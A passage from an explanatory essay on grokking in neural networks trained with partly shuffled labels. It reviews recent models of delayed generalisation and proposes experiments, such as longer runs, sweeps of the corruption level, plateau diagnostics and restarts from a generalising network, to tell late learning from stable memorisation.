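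A long delay doesn't always mean the data are close to a boundary like the one at d/N = 1/2. Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) prove in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* that a linear classifier can generalise late even when a fixed gap separates the two classes. In their model, an imbalance among the training points closest to the dividing line temporarily pushes the line to one side.

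A network could also get stuck in a poor solution even though a better one exists. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a three-layer linear network on data with two features to learn. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they kept the same settings but started it from a state in which it had learned only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the other.

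The network escaped because random differences between training batches occasionally push it over a barrier in the loss. Ersoy and Wiesner predict that the logarithm of the waiting time rises in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate. Their measurements fit this closely, although they varied only the learning rate. Full-batch training has no such randomness, so a trap of this kind would be permanent. But they put the network into the trap deliberately, and a linear network like theirs can't memorise its training set, so the experiment doesn't show that memorising transformers get trapped.

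*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a different cause in its own grokking experiments, where the steady pull of weight decay moved the network off the plateau without needing random jumps. At a weight decay of 0.1, the barrier-crossing formula predicted an escape about 1.7 times too early.

*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews this field and concludes that training near a critical point can produce long delays and sudden changes. Levi also worked on two of the solvable models behind that conclusion, so the review isn't independent support for it.

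All these models are much simpler than a transformer. In the linear classifier that Beck and colleagues studied, the loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck, so the data alone determine the end state. A transformer's loss can have many valleys, and its internal representations change during training. Beck and colleagues don't claim that separability causes grokking elsewhere. The models show that late, permanent and capped outcomes are all possible, but an experimenter has to test which one occurred in a particular transformer.

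### Four tests

Each explanation predicts different results if an experimenter returns to the transformer that Tang and colleagues trained with 20% shuffled labels:

| Test | Generalisation is late | Memorisation is stable | The rule is capped or masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train ten times longer | Test accuracy rises after step 60,000 | Test accuracy stays low | Test accuracy levels off below 100%, and filtering may raise it |
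| Vary corruption between 10% and 20% | A larger budget raises the tolerated level substantially | The tolerated level approaches a fixed limit | Final accuracy falls gradually and depends little on the budget |
| Track the weights on the plateau | The weight norm falls or the rule develops | Both stop changing, with little sign of the rule | The rule is already well developed |
| Start from a generalising network | It keeps the rule | It loses the rule | Test accuracy falls, but the rule remains in the weights |

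### Training for longer

A run of 600,000 steps would be long enough to detect many delays that a run of 60,000 would miss. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) trained networks on several modular tasks at once. At a weight decay of 0.1, the value Tang and colleagues used, the networks generalised after about 98,000 steps with two tasks and 152,000 with three. At a decay of 0.2 to 0.3, they needed 28,000 to 45,000 steps. The comparison is loose because learning several tasks differs from learning one with wrong labels, but it shows that generalisation can take more than 60,000 steps.

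The experimenter should record test accuracy throughout training, because a network can generalise and later lose the ability. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes this in networks trained on a fixed dataset for up to 10 million steps without weight decay. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) found a late decline both with and without weight decay, though it was more severe without.

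### Looking for a limit between 10% and 20%

Longer training at a single corruption level can't distinguish a very long wait from an infinite one. The way the wait changes with corruption is more informative. Suppose that networks need 30,000 steps at 10% corruption and 45,000 at 12%. The wait might continue to grow by half with every two percentage points, or it might diverge at 16%:

| Corruption | Steady slowdown | Divergence at 16% |
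|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 12% | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| 14% | 67,500 | 90,000 |
| 15% | 83,000 | 180,000 |
| 16% | 101,000 | Never |
| 20% | 228,000 | Never |

Under both curves, the highest tolerated corruption is about 13% with a budget of 60,000 steps. With 600,000 steps, it would rise to about 25% under the steady slowdown but only to 15.7% under the diverging curve. Unfinished runs should stay in the analysis as censored data.

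Every corruption level needs many runs. Near a threshold, a training set of a given size may or may not determine the rule, depending on which examples it contains. The experimenter should therefore vary the choice of training pairs and wrong labels as well as the initial weights. The experimenter should also look at individual runs, because an average test accuracy of 55% could mean that every network has a ceiling near 55% or that about half of them have generalised completely.

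Testing every percentage point from 10% to 20% with 20 runs each would take 220 runs. At the speed Tang and colleagues report, completing all 220 at 600,000 steps each would take about two weeks on one laptop.

### Watching the plateau

Test accuracy can stay flat while weight decay slowly shrinks the weights, as in the models of Musat and of Boursier and colleagues. If the weight norm is still falling at step 60,000, the network hasn't settled. The experimenter could also filter saved copies of the network to check whether the rule is becoming more accurate.

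A network's norm can fall because the network is finding a more compact way to memorise, so a falling norm doesn't guarantee that it is learning the rule. A constant norm doesn't prove that the network has settled permanently, either. The network that Ersoy and Wiesner trapped stayed on its plateau for thousands of epochs before leaving it.

Changing the batch size could help identify such a trap. In Ersoy and Wiesner's formula, halving the batch size halves the barrier's contribution to the logarithm of the wait, so a barrier that had made the wait a million times longer would make it only a thousand times longer. If weight decay drives the escape, the batch size should matter much less. But smaller batches also make networks more likely to ignore wrong labels, so faster generalisation wouldn't by itself prove that the network had been trapped.

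The curvature of the loss is another clue. Negative curvature at a point where the gradient is zero means that the loss decreases in some direction, so the network isn't at a stable minimum. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* found strongly negative curvature in networks without weight decay, yet those networks didn't generalise. The paper concludes that such a network would stay there indefinitely, but its finite runs can't establish that.

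### Starting from the rule

No finite run can prove that memorisation is permanent. A network that would generalise at step 600,001 has the same record up to step 600,000 as one that never would. In the model of Beck and colleagues, any training budget is too short for some training sets just below the boundary. They could prove permanence because they knew which property of the data determines the end state. Nobody has found an equivalent property for transformers trained on corrupted labels.

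An experimenter can test whether memorisation is the stable state by starting from a network that already generalises. If it is, the network should lose the rule, and this can happen within a finite run. Varma and colleagues used the same approach when they shrank the training set of networks that had generalised.

With p = 197, the experimenter could first train the transformer on only the correctly labelled examples in the corrupted training set, which should be enough for it to generalise, then add the wrongly labelled ones and continue with the same settings. Both stages must exclude the test pairs. A control run would add the same examples with correct labels, to check that restarting with more data doesn't itself disrupt the network. Accuracy might dip briefly after the switch, so only a lasting fall would count as losing the rule.

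If the network lost the rule and filtering found little trace of it, that would be much stronger evidence for stable memorisation than another failed run from a random start. It would show that training on these labels moves a network away from the rule even when it starts there. With full batches, small steps and ordinary weight decay, training steadily lowers the sum of the loss and the weight penalty, so the network couldn't return to the state it had left, though it might later find a different version of the rule. With AdamW and random batches, it could return even to the original state, and the experimenter could estimate how likely that is by comparing how often networks switch in each direction.

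If the network instead kept the rule for 600,000 steps, the wrong labels would not have made the rule unsustainable over that period, so the original failure would more likely have come from slow training or a trap. The network could still lose the rule later, so this result wouldn't prove that the rule is permanent either.

The starting point may determine the outcome over some range of corruption levels, as Varma and colleagues found for a range of small clean training sets. Repeating the two-stage experiment at every corruption level from 10% to 20% would show whether this also happens with wrong labels.
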